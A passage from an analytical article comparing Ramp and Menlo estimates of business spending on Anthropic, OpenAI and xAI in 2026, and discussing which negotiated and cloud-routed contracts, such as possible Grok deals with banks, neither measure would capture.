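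Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to present Anthropic as the leader. Its order for the top two companies matches Ramp's, but the size of Anthropic's lead does not. xAI could have a much larger share than Menlo's figures allow only if Menlo's estimate for the three leaders were badly wrong.

| | Ramp: share of businesses paying, October 2026 | Menlo: share of API spending, 2026 |
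|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.8% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | 31% |
| xAI | 6.3% | Part of the remaining 5% |

### Contracts that neither measure would catch

Ramp's data cover only its own customers' payments, which Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, describes as expenses on Ramp's cards and bill-payment platform. A large bank that negotiates a contract with xAI and pays through its own accounts department would not appear, and neither would a government agency or a company in Europe. A client that uses Grok through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud pays the cloud provider, so Ramp might not connect the payment with xAI.

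Large companies may also behave differently from the businesses in Ramp's sample. Benaich compares the index with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries from May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, whereas Ramp recorded payments from 55.9% of its customers in September. McKinsey counted individual respondents, 36% of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Respondents could also report using AI that their employers got free or as part of other software.

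Because of these gaps, Ramp's data would miss the kind of clients that xAI's engineers are known to have worked with. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have large negotiated contracts and sell through the same cloud companies, and have done so for longer. Adding the missing contracts would raise all three suppliers' totals, probably xAI's the least.

SpaceX's accounts include revenue from every contract but aren't detailed enough to show any single one. If the five lead banks on SpaceX's listing were each paying $20 million a year for Grok, they would add $25 million a quarter, or about 0.3% of the segment's revenue between July and September. If all five cancelled, the loss would not be noticeable among the changes in Anthropic's rent, Cursor's sales and X's advertising.
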